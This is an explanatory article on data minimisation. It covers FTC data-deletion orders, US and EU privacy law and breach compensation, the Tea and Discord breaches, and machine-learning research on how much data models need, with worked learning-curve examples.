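WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. In 2022 it paid $1.5 million over claims that it had collected children's data without proper parental consent and kept the data indefinitely. It had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. From then on, it also had to delete a child's data within a year after the child last used the app to track food or weight.

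The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. The FTC's 2023 order banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images, destroy the algorithms and other products developed from them, and tell the outside companies that held copies to do the same. The main wrong was the careless use of the system more than the amount of data collected, so orders to delete data and algorithms aren't limited to cases of over-collection.

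To carry out such an order, a company identifies the data the order covers and every model that used any of it. Under Everalbum's "in whole or in part" wording, a model must be deleted even if only one of its datasets is covered. A company without good training records will have trouble showing that a model didn't use the covered data. Companies must delete the affected models and their copies by the deadline and send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC doesn't have to inspect the models, but it can demand records and seek penalties if the statement proves false.

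The cost of these orders depends on whether the company can train a replacement. Everalbum's business, by then called Paravision, said that its newest face recognition model, released in September 2020, used no data from Ever users, so the order was much less damaging than it sounds. All three orders also concerned systems built for one task, which are cheaper to rebuild than a large general-purpose model.

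### Whether the limit should depend on disclosure

According to Roll Call, the SECURE Data Act would set a national standard under which companies could collect data that is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they have disclosed, and it would override state laws on the same subjects. The act would require consent for sensitive data and let people opt out of some other uses of their data.

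Business groups and House Republicans argue that one federal privacy law is better than dozens of state laws. The Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* (2026) describes inconsistent duties for companies and uneven protection for consumers. Protection is indeed uneven, since more than half the states have no such law. Critics also complain that limits like Maryland's can block uses that people value but never requested from the company holding the data. Mayer Brown (2026), representing companies before Maryland's legislature, gave the examples of checking the identity of someone met online, tracing unwanted callers, planning family reunions and exposing scams. Privacy Daily's *Businesses Must Soon Comply With Novel Md. Data Minimization Law* (2025) reports a trade association's prediction that some advertisers could leave Maryland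 rather than comply. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1365* (2025) would have replaced the product-based limit on ordinary data with "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary", but the attorney general's guide still gives the original wording.

Supporters of stricter limits say a disclosure rule barely limits anything. Fitzgerald (2026), deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the House committee that a minimisation rule works only if it restricts how much data companies collect and how they use it. She argued that the bill would let companies do as they like if they mention it in a policy that few people read. Cliff Bentz, a Republican on the committee, admitted that he scrolls through policies and clicks "yes". A coalition of 18 attorneys general and state agencies also opposes the bill, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General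 Brown Opposes Federal Legislation That Would Weaken State Privacy Protections* (2026).

The argument for a uniform rule is sound, but a uniform rule could be strict or lenient. The bipartisan federal bill of 2022 would have both tied collection to the requested product and overridden most state laws. Mayer Brown's examples are a better objection to this kind of rule, because a person being looked up hasn't requested a product. A legislature could address this with specific exceptions, as Maryland does for fraud, but it would have to anticipate each one.

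Constantin (2026), in *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data*, quotes Oregon's attorney general as saying "People bought a car, not a tracking device". The case against GM was easier to make partly because its policy denied the sales. If GM had disclosed them, a disclosure-based rule would have protected drivers' location data only by requiring consent, and their braking records perhaps only if they opted out. California could still have objected that drivers didn't expect the sales. Maryland's current law would prohibit selling the location data whatever the policy said.

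## Breaches, compensation claims and lost trust

Surplus data can be expensive even if no regulator notices it, because someone may steal it. Deleting data rarely prevents an attack, but it limits what the attacker can take.

Suppose an online wine shop has 5,000 active customers. It checks each new customer's age against a photo of an identity document, and it has never deleted a photo or closed an old account, so it also holds the records of 45,000 former customers. An intruder copies everything, including the passport and licence numbers of all 50,000 people. If the shop had kept only what it needed, the intruder would have got only the names, addresses and recent orders of the 5,000 active customers.

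The extra fields change the shop's legal duties. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must report a breach to the supervisory authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A leaked list of wine orders might not reach that level, but leaked identity documents almost certainly would. If letters, a helpline and credit monitoring cost €10 a person, the shop must spend €500,000 on the 50,000 people affected, which it might have avoided entirely. Those people can also claim compensation. At €100 each, a figure Germany's highest civil court has accepted, their claims could total up to €5 million, compared with €500,000 for the active customers alone.

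Other costs hardly depend on the amount of data. Investigators have to find out how the intruder got in whether the shop lost 5,000 records or 50,000. The average cost per stolen record that security vendors publish is therefore a poor guide to what a firm would save by deleting half its files. Fines depend partly on the amount of data. Slaughter and May's *Cyber enforcement* (2026) reports that the ICO's 2025 fines for cyber breaches in the UK went to firms that had lost sensitive data or large numbers of records. One of those firms, DPP Law, had lost data on only 791 people, but the files concerned their court cases and legal advice.

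### Tea's verification photos

Tea is an American app on which women anonymously look up and comment on men they are dating. To keep men out, it required new users to take a selfie and, until 2023, to upload a photo of a driving licence or other identity document. Its privacy policy said that these photos would be "deleted immediately following the completion of the verification process", as National Law Review's *Safest Space to Spill the Tea?* (2025) reports.

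On 25 July 2025 Tea discovered that someone had accessed an old storage system. In its *Update Regarding Cybersecurity Incident*, Tea reported losing about 72,000 images from before February 2024. Around 13,000 were selfies and identity photos from the sign-up check, and 59,000 came from posts, comments and direct messages. The sign-up photos are the clearest case of surplus data, since Tea needed to look at each one only once.

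Tea said it had archived the data to meet law enforcement requirements on cyberbullying, but it didn't name a law. A bullying investigation might justify keeping an abusive post and the account details behind it. Such an investigation seems a much weaker reason for keeping the driving licences of women nobody had accused of anything, and Tea had told these women it would delete their licences.

The company also said it had no evidence that anyone could link the photos to particular users within the app. But a photo of a woman's licence could identify her without that link. A month later, Tea told recipients of its *Notice of a Data Breach* that their image included some combination of name, date of birth, and licence, passport or other government identification number. In *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*, the software developer Simon Willison says that many photos also contained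 hidden location data and that maps of Tea users were soon circulating online. Phones often attach coordinates to pictures automatically, but Tea didn't need them to check a face and could have removed them when the photos were uploaded.

Tea's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* (2025) lists 4,244 affected people, far fewer than the number of images. Tea offered each of them two years of free credit monitoring. The form covers names or other identifiers taken in combination with further information, so the figure probably leaves out women who had sent only a selfie. If Tea had kept its promise, the breach would have exposed no licences, and Tea would probably have had to notify very few people.

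Deleting data after verification would not have prevented all the harm. 404 Media's *Tea User Files Class Action After Women's Safety App Exposes Data* reports that a second leak exposed more than a million direct messages, some only days old. Those messages were part of the service, so only better security would have protected them.

Users sued within days. In September 2025 a federal court in California combined several of their class actions. *Tea Dating Advice*, a case page by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, lists the combined suit as pending. MLex's *Tea dating app moves to dismiss amended privacy complaint related to breach* (2026) reports that Tea asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the users rely on speculative future harm. This is a standard defence in the United States because federal courts can hear a claim only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury.

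### Discord's appeals queue

The chat platform Discord began checking the ages of British and Australian users in 2025. It told them that their images would be "deleted directly after" confirmation, according to Computing's *Discord breach sparks privacy fears as proof-of-age IDs leak through third-party provider*. Discord's age-check vendor, k-ID, seems to have kept this promise. Tony Allen, writing for the scheme that certifies k-ID, says in *Discord Security Incident* (2025) that k-ID never stores identity documents and that the intruders did not breach its systems.

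But automated checks make mistakes, and users wrongly classed as children could appeal. Customer support staff handled the appeals and examined photos of the users' documents by hand, so the photos passed through an ordinary support system, along with billing questions and complaints.

In autumn 2025 intruders got into that system and tried to extort money from Discord. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reports that about 70,000 users may have had identity photos exposed. The intruders may also have taken names, email addresses, IP addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and conversations with support staff. They claimed to have over 2 million identity photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord's figure is more credible because extortionists gain from exaggerating,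 but Discord has an obvious interest in a low number.

Discord blamed its support contractor, 5CA. According to Cyber Daily, 5CA denied any breach of its systems and said it had never handled identity documents for Discord. Either way, Discord was the controller and had to know where copies of the documents were. It could not blame the age-check laws either. Biometric Update's *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach* points out that none of the authorities behind those laws requires or recommends keeping the documents.

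Many firms probably leave a similar gap by applying a deletion rule to the main system and forgetting exceptions such as appeals, refunds and emailed attachments. EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) reports that Discord has stopped routing documents through its general ticketing system and now uses specialist vendors. According to Discord's help pages, users should now correct a wrong result by trying another method instead of contacting support, and the company receives only the user's age group.

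The breach made it harder for Discord to introduce age checks worldwide. When it announced them in February 2026, many users didn't trust it with their documents. Discord had also run a test with another vendor, Persona, in which submitted information could be stored for up to seven days (Fortune, 2026). Within weeks, Discord postponed the worldwide launch from March to the second half of the year. It said Persona had not met its new requirement that facial age estimation happen entirely on the user's device. A proposed class action over the breach, *Uceta v. Discord*, dates from 7 October 2025 (Chloe Gocher, *Class Action Claims Discord Failed to Prevent Data Breach*).

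### Compensation under Article 82

In Europe, anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" from an infringement of the GDPR has a right to compensation from the controller or processor under Article 82. Material damage is financial, such as money lost to a fraudster. Non-material damage includes distress and fear.

In the *Österreichische Post* case of May 2023, the Court of Justice held that a claimant must show an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them. An infringement alone isn't enough, so a subscriber can't claim money merely because a newsletter form required a birthday. But national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Compensation makes up for the damage and doesn't punish the controller, so a company that behaved outrageously owes no more than a careless one that caused the same damage.

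Most victims of a breach can't show that anyone has used their data. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed data on about six million people. It held that a well-founded fear of future misuse can itself be damage, but a purely hypothetical risk isn't enough. The Court went further in another Bulgarian case in October 2024, holding that even a brief loss of control over one's data can be damage, without any further tangible consequences.

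The reasoning is that the GDPR is supposed to give people control over their data, so losing that control is itself a harm. A woman whose licence number is on a public forum can't retrieve it, and for years she has to judge whether unexpected calls from "the bank" are genuine. Critics reply that most people affected by a large breach notice no difference in their lives, and that small payments to millions of them mainly benefit the lawyers who collect the claims.

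In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that losing control of personal data is enough for compensation, even without proof of misuse or particular anxiety. The case arose after strangers matched phone numbers to Facebook profiles and later published data on 533 million users. The court saw no objection to an award of around €100. It also doubted whether Facebook's default setting, which let anyone find a user by phone number, was consistent with data minimisation. About six million of the users were German, so paying each of them €100 would total around €600 million. The actual total is far smaller because most victims never sue.

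Excess data may also make a claim easier to win. A hack doesn't prove that a company's security was inadequate, and a company that can show its precautions were appropriate may escape liability for poor security. That defence doesn't help if the company should no longer have had the file, because keeping it was itself an infringement. The causal link is also direct, since the thief could not have taken a file that the company had deleted on time.

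British courts have been less receptive to such claims. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a mass claim for loss of control over personal data, brought on behalf of around four million iPhone users under the law that preceded the GDPR. The law firm Slaughter and May thinks a recent preliminary ruling against the outsourcing company Capita, which lost data on about 6.7 million people, may offer claimants a more workable route. The court let the claims continue for now without details about each person, but it may still have to assess damages individually.

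### Brillen Rottler and the right of access

People often learn that a company holds too much about them by making a request under Article 15, which entitles them to a copy of their data. In March 2023 an Austrian man subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Arnsberg, Germany. Thirteen days later he asked for access to his data. The optician refused because blog posts and lawyers' newsletters described him as someone who subscribed to newsletters, requested access and then demanded compensation. He demanded at least €1,000, and the optician asked the local court to declare that he was owed nothing.

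The Court of Justice held in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC*, decided on 19 March 2026, that Article 82 covers damage from a breach of the right of access as well as damage from the processing of data, which had been unclear. A company that wrongly ignores an access request may therefore owe compensation even if it handled the data lawfully. Damage can include loss of control over one's data or uncertainty about whether a company is processing it.

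The Court also held that a company may refuse even a first request as "excessive" if the person made it with an abusive intention, such as artificially creating the conditions for compensation. The company must demonstrate that intention. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), lists the relevant circumstances, including whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon the request followed and how they behaved. A public record of the person making many similar requests and claims can support the company's case.

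Claimants must still prove that they suffered the damage, and their own conduct must not be its determining cause. A man who subscribes to provoke a refusal will struggle to meet either condition. The law firm Reed Smith concludes that merely alleging fear won't be enough. That probably makes little difference to someone in Tea's position whose passport number has leaked, but it matters much more to someone whose only complaint is an unanswered email.

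In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making refusals easier by letting a company refuse if it had reasonable grounds to believe that a person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor advised keeping the current burden of proof, according to Mondaq. For a company that holds little data, refusing is rarely worth the trouble. If the optician had stored only an email address and a sign-up date, it could have answered in two lines, and the man would have had no grounds to sue.

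### Rodriguez v Google

In *Rodriguez v Google*, a class action filed in 2020, an American jury awarded damages for excess data collection even though there had been no breach. The plaintiffs had switched off a Google account setting called Web & App Activity, but Google kept receiving data about what they did in other companies' apps, through analytics code that the apps' developers had built in.

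On 3 September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found Google liable on two of three privacy claims and awarded $425.7 million. The class covered about 98 million smartphones between July 2016 and September 2024 (Fortune, 2025), so the award was about $4 per device. The plaintiffs had asked for more than $31 billion. *Jury Rules Google Must Pay $425 Million in Class Action Over Privacy* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that the jury found no malice, which ruled out punitive damages. Google said the decision reflected a misunderstanding of how its products work.

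In January 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to break up the class. Google had argued that liability depended on individual circumstances. The plaintiffs' theory was that collecting data after promising not to was inherently offensive, and the judge found this "perfectly susceptible to collective proof", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Stuck With $425.7 Million Verdict in Privacy-Switch Case* (2026). Unlike Tea's users, the plaintiffs therefore did not have to argue about future harm. But the judge refused to make Google hand over $2.36 billion in profits, according to Law360's *Rodriguez et al v. Google LLC et al*.

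In August 2026 the judge awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $146.8 million (Law360, *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*), which leaves less than $3 per device. He then rejected Google's attempt to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google*, 2026). Google has since appealed (MediaPost, *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict*, 2026), so the users may wait a long time for their money.

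Even so, the award is over thirty times what General Motors agreed to pay California over its drivers' data. It is less of a warning to companies that never promised to limit their data collection, because the case depended on a switch that did not work as users were told.

### How much reputation a breach costs

Companies often say that losing customers' trust would hurt more than any fine. Economists have tested this mostly with event studies, which compare a company's share price in the days around an announcement with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market.

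Share prices fall only slightly on average after a company announces a breach. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) studied 79 breaches and found a drop of about 0.6% by the day after the announcement, which was soon no longer statistically significant. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) studied more than 800 disclosures between 2005 and 2014 and found an average fall of less than 0.3%. It also found that, except after a few catastrophic breaches, the companies' later accounting results did not differ significantly from those of similar firms.

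Kamiya, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms*, found that shares fell by roughly 1% over three days when attackers obtained customers' personal financial information, but found no clear fall when they did not. Large companies and retailers also had slower sales growth after attacks that exposed this information. This is the best evidence from share prices that holding fewer sensitive fields protects a firm's value as well as its customers.

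*Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches* (Lending, Minnick and Schorno, 2018) estimated that breached companies' shares lagged by 3.5% over the following year, and that breached banks lost deposits. Estimates over a year are less reliable than those over three days, because more unrelated events affect a company in that time.

Customers react to data breaches, though not always by leaving. *The Effect of a Data Breach Announcement on Customer Behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) compared a retailer's customers whose data had leaked with others whose data had not. The affected customers spent significantly less, but some moved to the retailer's other sales channels, and the most loyal were the most forgiving. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on up to 87 million users, Facebook's shares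 fell by about 18% in under two weeks but recovered by mid-May. Its monthly users rose from 2.13 billion to 2.32 billion over the year. In July, the shares fell by 19% in a single day after the company forecast slower growth, which it attributed partly to giving users more privacy choices.

These studies measure losses to shareholders, mostly at large listed companies. Tea's users could be worse off for years without any effect on a share price. If investors and customers punish breaches only lightly, a company has little commercial reason to delete data that might be useful, and most of the pressure to do so has to come from regulators and courts.

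### The cost of holding less

Holding less data also has disadvantages. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large global cloud-computing provider to study how companies responded to the GDPR. They compared EU firms with similar American firms before and after the regulation took effect, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

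The comparison suggests that EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they otherwise would have. The economists modelled how companies combine data and computing to produce information, and found that the two are strong complements, so a firm with less data can't easily make up for it with more computing. On average, the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. The effect on production costs varied widely between firms and industries, and was larger for those that rely heavily on data.

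The storage figure doesn't show how much of the missing 26% was useful. Some of it may be old test databases like Digi's and archives like Deutsche Wohnen's, whose loss wouldn't harm a business. The fall in computing suggests that firms had been using some of the data, although the law also aims to reduce computing on data that a firm had no right to keep. The study covers the GDPR as a whole, including consent rules, paperwork and the threat of fines, so the share of the 20% due to data minimisation is unknown. It also leaves out the benefits, such as breaches that exposed fewer people because firms no longer held the data.

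## Measuring how much data a machine-learning model needs

A railway can judge whether it needs a passenger's title by asking whether it could provide the journey without it. This test doesn't work for machine-learning models because they derive their rules from large numbers of examples. A model can usually do without any single example, but almost any extra one might improve it slightly.

In *Incompatible*, Zarsky (2017) argued that the GDPR's rules on purpose and minimisation can't be reconciled with large-scale data analysis. He expected that many of the rules would quickly become irrelevant, or that firms would switch to less efficient ways of analysing data, which would harm European innovation without necessarily giving people more privacy. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova (2016) were less categorical in *Regime Change?*. They thought the GDPR tightened the rules on collection but had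 a more mixed effect on reuse and retention.

The computer scientist Asia Biega and the law professor Michèle Finck replied to the critics in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021). They accept that firms' current practices appear to conflict with the two principles but deny that the principles are unworkable. Research on search engines, translation, image recognition and recommendations had found that each additional batch of data improves results less than the one before, so many systems could work with far less. Biega and Finck think the main obstacle is that nobody has told engineers how to measure necessity.

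This is a good answer for systems with a defined task, such as ranking search results, but a weaker one to critics who want firms to be free to explore data without a question in mind, because such exploration has no defined result to measure. Hoofnagle and colleagues think the GDPR rejects many business models based on such exploration.

### Tying necessity to performance

A firm can make a vague purpose such as "improving our services" specific by stating which function it wants to improve and how it will measure the improvement. A film site might say that it collects ratings to reduce the average error in its predictions of what customers will like. On this performance-based reading, more data is necessary only while it improves the stated measure, so the site should stop collecting ratings when the error stops falling.

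Biega and Finck point out that the firm still has to pick a measure, and a change is often an improvement on one measure but not on another. Many measures also stand in for something harder to observe, as clicks do for satisfaction. The firm must then decide whether the data has to improve results for customers on average or for the particular person who supplies it.

The customer may also have a purpose for the data. Someone who rates films to keep a diary of what they have watched needs the site to store every rating, even if ten would be enough for good recommendations. The site could store the diary separately and not use it for recommendations.

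Researchers have applied this reading both to training data, which a model learns from, and to inference data, such as a person's viewing history, which a finished model uses to produce a result for that person. A firm may need a lot of one and very little of the other.

### Recommendations from seven ratings

Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, tested the idea on recommender systems, which predict what people will like from their own and other people's past choices. Their main dataset was about 170,000 film ratings by 2,500 people, taken from the public MovieLens collection. They checked the results on a similar number of ratings from Google's location service.

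The researchers gave the system all the ratings from 70% of the users and at most 1, 3, 7, 15 or 100 ratings from each of the others. They then measured how well it predicted ratings they had held back. A limit of seven ratings excluded, on average, 90% of the data available on those other users.

One study compared two common algorithms for predicting film ratings. A nearest-neighbour algorithm predicts a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Its typical error, on a scale from half a star to five stars, rose from 0.915 with all the data to 1.013 with seven randomly chosen ratings. Choosing the seven films that most other people had rated limited the error to 0.966. The error of matrix factorisation, which summarises each person and film as a short list of numbers, rose only from 0.818 to 0.843.

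These small differences make the method look somewhat better than it is. Three, three and a half and four stars made up 61% of the ratings, so even a crude guess is seldom far off. For matrix factorisation, the researchers also added the trimmed profiles to the full data one at a time. This shows that a system can do without most of one person's ratings while it has everyone else's, which is a much weaker result than doing without most of everyone's ratings.

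The averages also hid substantial losses for some individuals. Losses varied most among people who had rated few films and people with unusual tastes. The users who had been getting the most accurate predictions tended to lose the most. Biega and colleagues describe them as people whom the system underserves, which is puzzling because their low error on the full data means it had been serving them well. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, since an unusually low error has more room to rise than to fall.

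The researchers tried to explain the losses using six characteristics, including the number of ratings and the variety of genres. These explained at most about 10% of the variation for the nearest-neighbour algorithm. They explained up to 40% for matrix factorisation, but only when the system kept just a person's favourite or least favourite films. A firm therefore can't easily predict who will lose out. If it has to maintain quality for every customer instead of the average customer, it can cut much less data.

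### When to stop collecting

Those experiments began with complete profiles and trimmed them, but a firm that is still gathering data needs to know when it has enough. In *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021) proposed a stopping rule based on the learning curve, which relates a model's error to the amount of training data.

The firm collects a small batch of data, trains the model on samples of increasing size and records the error each time on a separate set of test data. It fits a curve to these results and works out how steeply the error is still falling. If the next record would reduce the error by less than a threshold set in advance, the firm stops collecting data. Otherwise it collects another batch and fits the curve again.

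A simple learning curve has the form c + a·n^(−b), where n is the number of records. The constant c is the error that no amount of data can remove, a sets the size of the avoidable error, and b sets how quickly that error shrinks. The gain from one more record is the slope of the curve, a·b·n^(−b−1).

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5. With 100 records the avoidable error is 0.1, and one more record reduces it by about 0.0005. If the threshold is one millionth, the firm stops collecting when 0.5·n^(−1.5) = 0.000001. That gives n^1.5 = 500,000, so n is about 6,300 and the avoidable error is roughly 0.013. If the error is the share of predictions that are wrong, a record is worth collecting under this threshold only if it prevents at least one mistake per million predictions.

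The constant c doesn't affect the stopping point. A model with a high c may still perform badly when the firm stops, but more data of the same kind wouldn't fix that. The threshold has a large effect. If the firm sets it at one ten-millionth, it collects about 29,200 records, over four and a half times as many, and reduces the avoidable error from 0.013 to about 0.006.

Real learning curves tend to have an early stage where the model has too little data to be reliable, a middle stage of steady improvement, and a late stage where extra data barely helps. A single formula fitted to the first two stages usually overestimates the improvement in the third, so the firm stops collecting data too late. Shanmugam and colleagues therefore fit a separate curve to each stage.

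One comparison of the methods used 1,500 people's ratings of local businesses and a threshold of two ten-millionths per rating. A firm that could see the true curve would have stopped after collecting 42% of the available data. A firm using the three-part curve would have stopped at 41%, and one using the simple formula from the example above would have stopped at 53%, or 62% without the constant c. With another formula, which flattens out too early, it would have stopped at 25%. A firm could defend any of these as a standard way to fit a curve, and its choice could more than double the data it collects.

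The researchers recommend choosing records at random, which spreads the burden across users and produces a smoother curve. They tested two algorithms that ask for the most informative records first. These needed less data overall but took a large share of it from a small number of users, and they did worse when the starting data left out some users or businesses.

The rule works less well for individuals. For roughly 20% of users, predictions got worse as the system collected more data. Some of this is noise, because each person has few test ratings, but extra data that doesn't represent someone's tastes can also make predictions less accurate.

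### The smallest dataset that still works

A stopping rule limits the number of records but treats them all alike. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) set out a more exact problem. They treat the training data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each kind of information, such as age or income. The firm decides whether to keep or delete the value in each cell. The goal is to keep as few cells as possible while ensuring that a model trained on what remains performs almost as well as one trained on the whole table. The permitted loss of performance, α, is measured on the original, complete data.

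Deciding cell by cell, rather than keeping or dropping whole columns, allows the data kept to differ between people. For example, a lender may need the age, income and job history of every applicant, but the medical history of only some.

Finding the exact answer is impractical because the firm would have to train a new model for every possible set of deletions, and a table of 1,000 people and ten columns has 2^10,000 such sets. The researchers used three approximate methods and compared them with simpler ones, such as dropping whole columns or random rows.

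One dataset covered 11,162 customers in a bank's telemarketing campaign. The best method cut the training data to 18.75% of its original size with a 2% drop in accuracy, and to 6.25% with a 5% drop. Much of the data was therefore unnecessary for that task.

The researchers then ran the same method five times on the bank data, changing only the random starting conditions and keeping a quarter of the cells each time. No two runs shared more than 25.51% of their selections. A customer's income could be kept as "necessary" in one run and deleted in the next. Many different selections are sufficient here and hardly any item is indispensable, so the firm can show that it needs about a quarter of the table but not that it needs that customer's income. This is awkward for a legal test of whether a particular item is necessary.

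### Smaller datasets are not always safer

Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether their smaller datasets would protect people better in a leak, by simulating two attacks.

In a re-identification attack, the attacker already has information about someone and looks for the matching row in the leaked table. A risk of 1 means that the attacker always ranks the right row first. One test used 1,797 images of handwritten digits, treating each image as a person and each pixel as a piece of information about that person. With most methods, the risk was still close to 1 when only about 20% of the data was left, because the remaining pixels were enough to tell the images apart. On the bank data the risk fell more, though not in proportion to the size of the dataset.

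In a reconstruction attack, the attacker guesses the deleted values from the remaining ones, using patterns in public data. If income usually rises with age and seniority, deleting the income column doesn't hide much. The risk of reconstruction remained significant even in the smallest datasets.

The re-identification test was severe because the simulated attacker held a complete copy of the original data. Such an attacker learns little from finding the right row, apart from the outcome the model was meant to predict. Real attackers usually know less, but the results are still a good reason not to assume that a smaller file is safer. In the study on film ratings, Biega and colleagues found that as few as two ratings, on average, were enough to single out a user in a system that kept only three ratings per person.

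Re-identification risk depends on how data is deleted as well as how much. Removing rows at random reduced the risk steadily, because a person who is no longer in the table can't be found there. Dropping whole columns didn't reduce it effectively, because the remaining columns could still identify people. Re-identification risk and reconstruction risk also don't rise and fall together, as the digit images were easier to re-identify than the bank customers but harder to reconstruct.

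Ganesh and colleagues then added a privacy score for each column, which made their method more likely to delete columns with many distinct values, since these tend to identify people. This cut the re-identification risk by more than half with the same loss of accuracy. A similar score for columns that are easy to guess from others had a smaller effect on reconstruction. Giving the privacy score too much weight worsened the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, though it was still better than ignoring privacy.

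Later work measures privacy risk separately. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, the first systematic survey of the field, distinguish a dataset's size from its usefulness and from the risk it creates. They call counting the sensitive columns a naive measure because it ignores the correlations that make reconstruction possible. They also consider where an attacker might get in. Data can leak during collection, from storage or through the trained model, and deleting a column after collection does not protect people whose data leaked while it was being collected. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) takes the same approach to software that detects unusual events in video. It compares ways of reducing the footage by how well the software still detects those events and how much private information another model can infer from what is left.

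### Who sets the threshold

Each of these methods depends on a number that the law doesn't specify. British and Norwegian regulators have suggested that firms look at learning curves, but Biega and Finck found that the regulators' guidance lacks operational detail. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest asking users what they would accept, or choosing a threshold so small that nobody would notice the difference.

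The choice can greatly affect how much data is needed. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, measured how much of each person's viewing or listening history a recommender system must use to keep a set percentage of its original quality for that person. Their most effective method usually started with the full history and repeatedly removed the item whose loss reduced quality least, until removing another would have pushed quality below the limit. They tested a simple algorithm, ItemKNN, and a more accurate one, EASE. The table gives the smallest share of the history that any of their main methods had to keep.

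| Data | EASE, 98% of quality | EASE, 100% of quality | ItemKNN, 98% of quality | ItemKNN, 100% of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix (films) | 49.3% | 98.5% | 27.0% | 92.5% |
| MovieLens (films) | 60.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.9% |
| Million Song Dataset (music) | 67.3% | 97.8% | 49.1% | 88.2% |

Accepting a 2% loss in quality halves the "necessary" data for the recommendation model EASE on the Netflix dataset. Leysen and colleagues conclude that arguably arbitrary technical choices determine what counts as necessary, and that a universal standard would be difficult to apply.

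Taken literally, the Court of Justice's "just as effectively" standard in *Mousse* corresponds to the 100% column and would let a film service keep nearly everything, but the court's proportionality reasoning in *Schrems* supports a lower figure. A regulator could reasonably start from proportionality for film recommendations, where a 2% loss hurts nobody, and demand much closer to full quality from a system that detects tumours. In either case, the firm's justification would be more credible if it had chosen the figure before seeing how much data each option would let it keep.

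The firm also chooses the model, and Biega and Finck worry that choosing one that needs a lot of data could entitle the firm to collect more. In the worked example, if b is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the model learns more slowly, and the same threshold of one millionth lets the firm collect about 16,300 records instead of 6,300. The avoidable error when the firm stops collecting is still about 0.054, four times as high. Shanmugam and colleagues warn that a firm acting in bad faith could choose such a model to justify collecting more data. A regulator can reply that the firm doesn't need the extra data if an equally good model that needs less is available.

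That reply is harder to use when the better model needs more data. On Netflix data, EASE with about half of each user's history still gave better recommendations than ItemKNN with all of it. A regulator that insisted on the model needing the least data would be forcing a worse service on customers, and the GDPR doesn't clearly give it that power.

Timing is also a practical problem, because the duty to minimise begins when a firm asks for data, but the firm can't measure what it could do without until it has some. Leysen and colleagues needed the full history before they could shorten it, and for Netflix users with the longest histories they had to run EASE about 60,000 times per person. Shorter histories take much less computation, but less can be removed from them. Collecting data in batches reduces the problem but still requires starting data and a representative test set. A firm could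 get these from volunteers who agree to share more than the service requires.

### Models without a single task

All these experiments concern models that do one task. A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can do more tasks than its developer could list, so it has no obvious measure of performance to fit a curve to.

The developer could measure the error that training reduces, which for a language model is the error in predicting the next piece of text. This produces a learning curve, but it is a poor test of whether the data is necessary. A web page containing someone's home address makes the model slightly better at predicting other pages that contain the same address, so the address counts as useful even though no legitimate purpose requires the model to know it.

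Practical tests would come closer to measuring what users want. But performance on different tasks levels off at different amounts of data, and a developer who wants to keep collecting can nearly always find a rare language or obscure subject where more text still helps. Staab and colleagues note that critics question whether large models can stay competitive if developers minimise personal data. The studies described here can't settle that question, since the largest dataset that Ganesh and colleagues describe in detail has about 11,000 rows.

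A more realistic test would examine a category of data instead of each record. A developer could train two small trial models, one with personal social media posts and one without, and compare them on the tasks it has named. If they performed equally well, the developer would have trouble showing that it needed the posts. But results from small models may not carry over to large ones, and the test can't show whether the developer has a legal basis for using the posts.

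### Unequal losses

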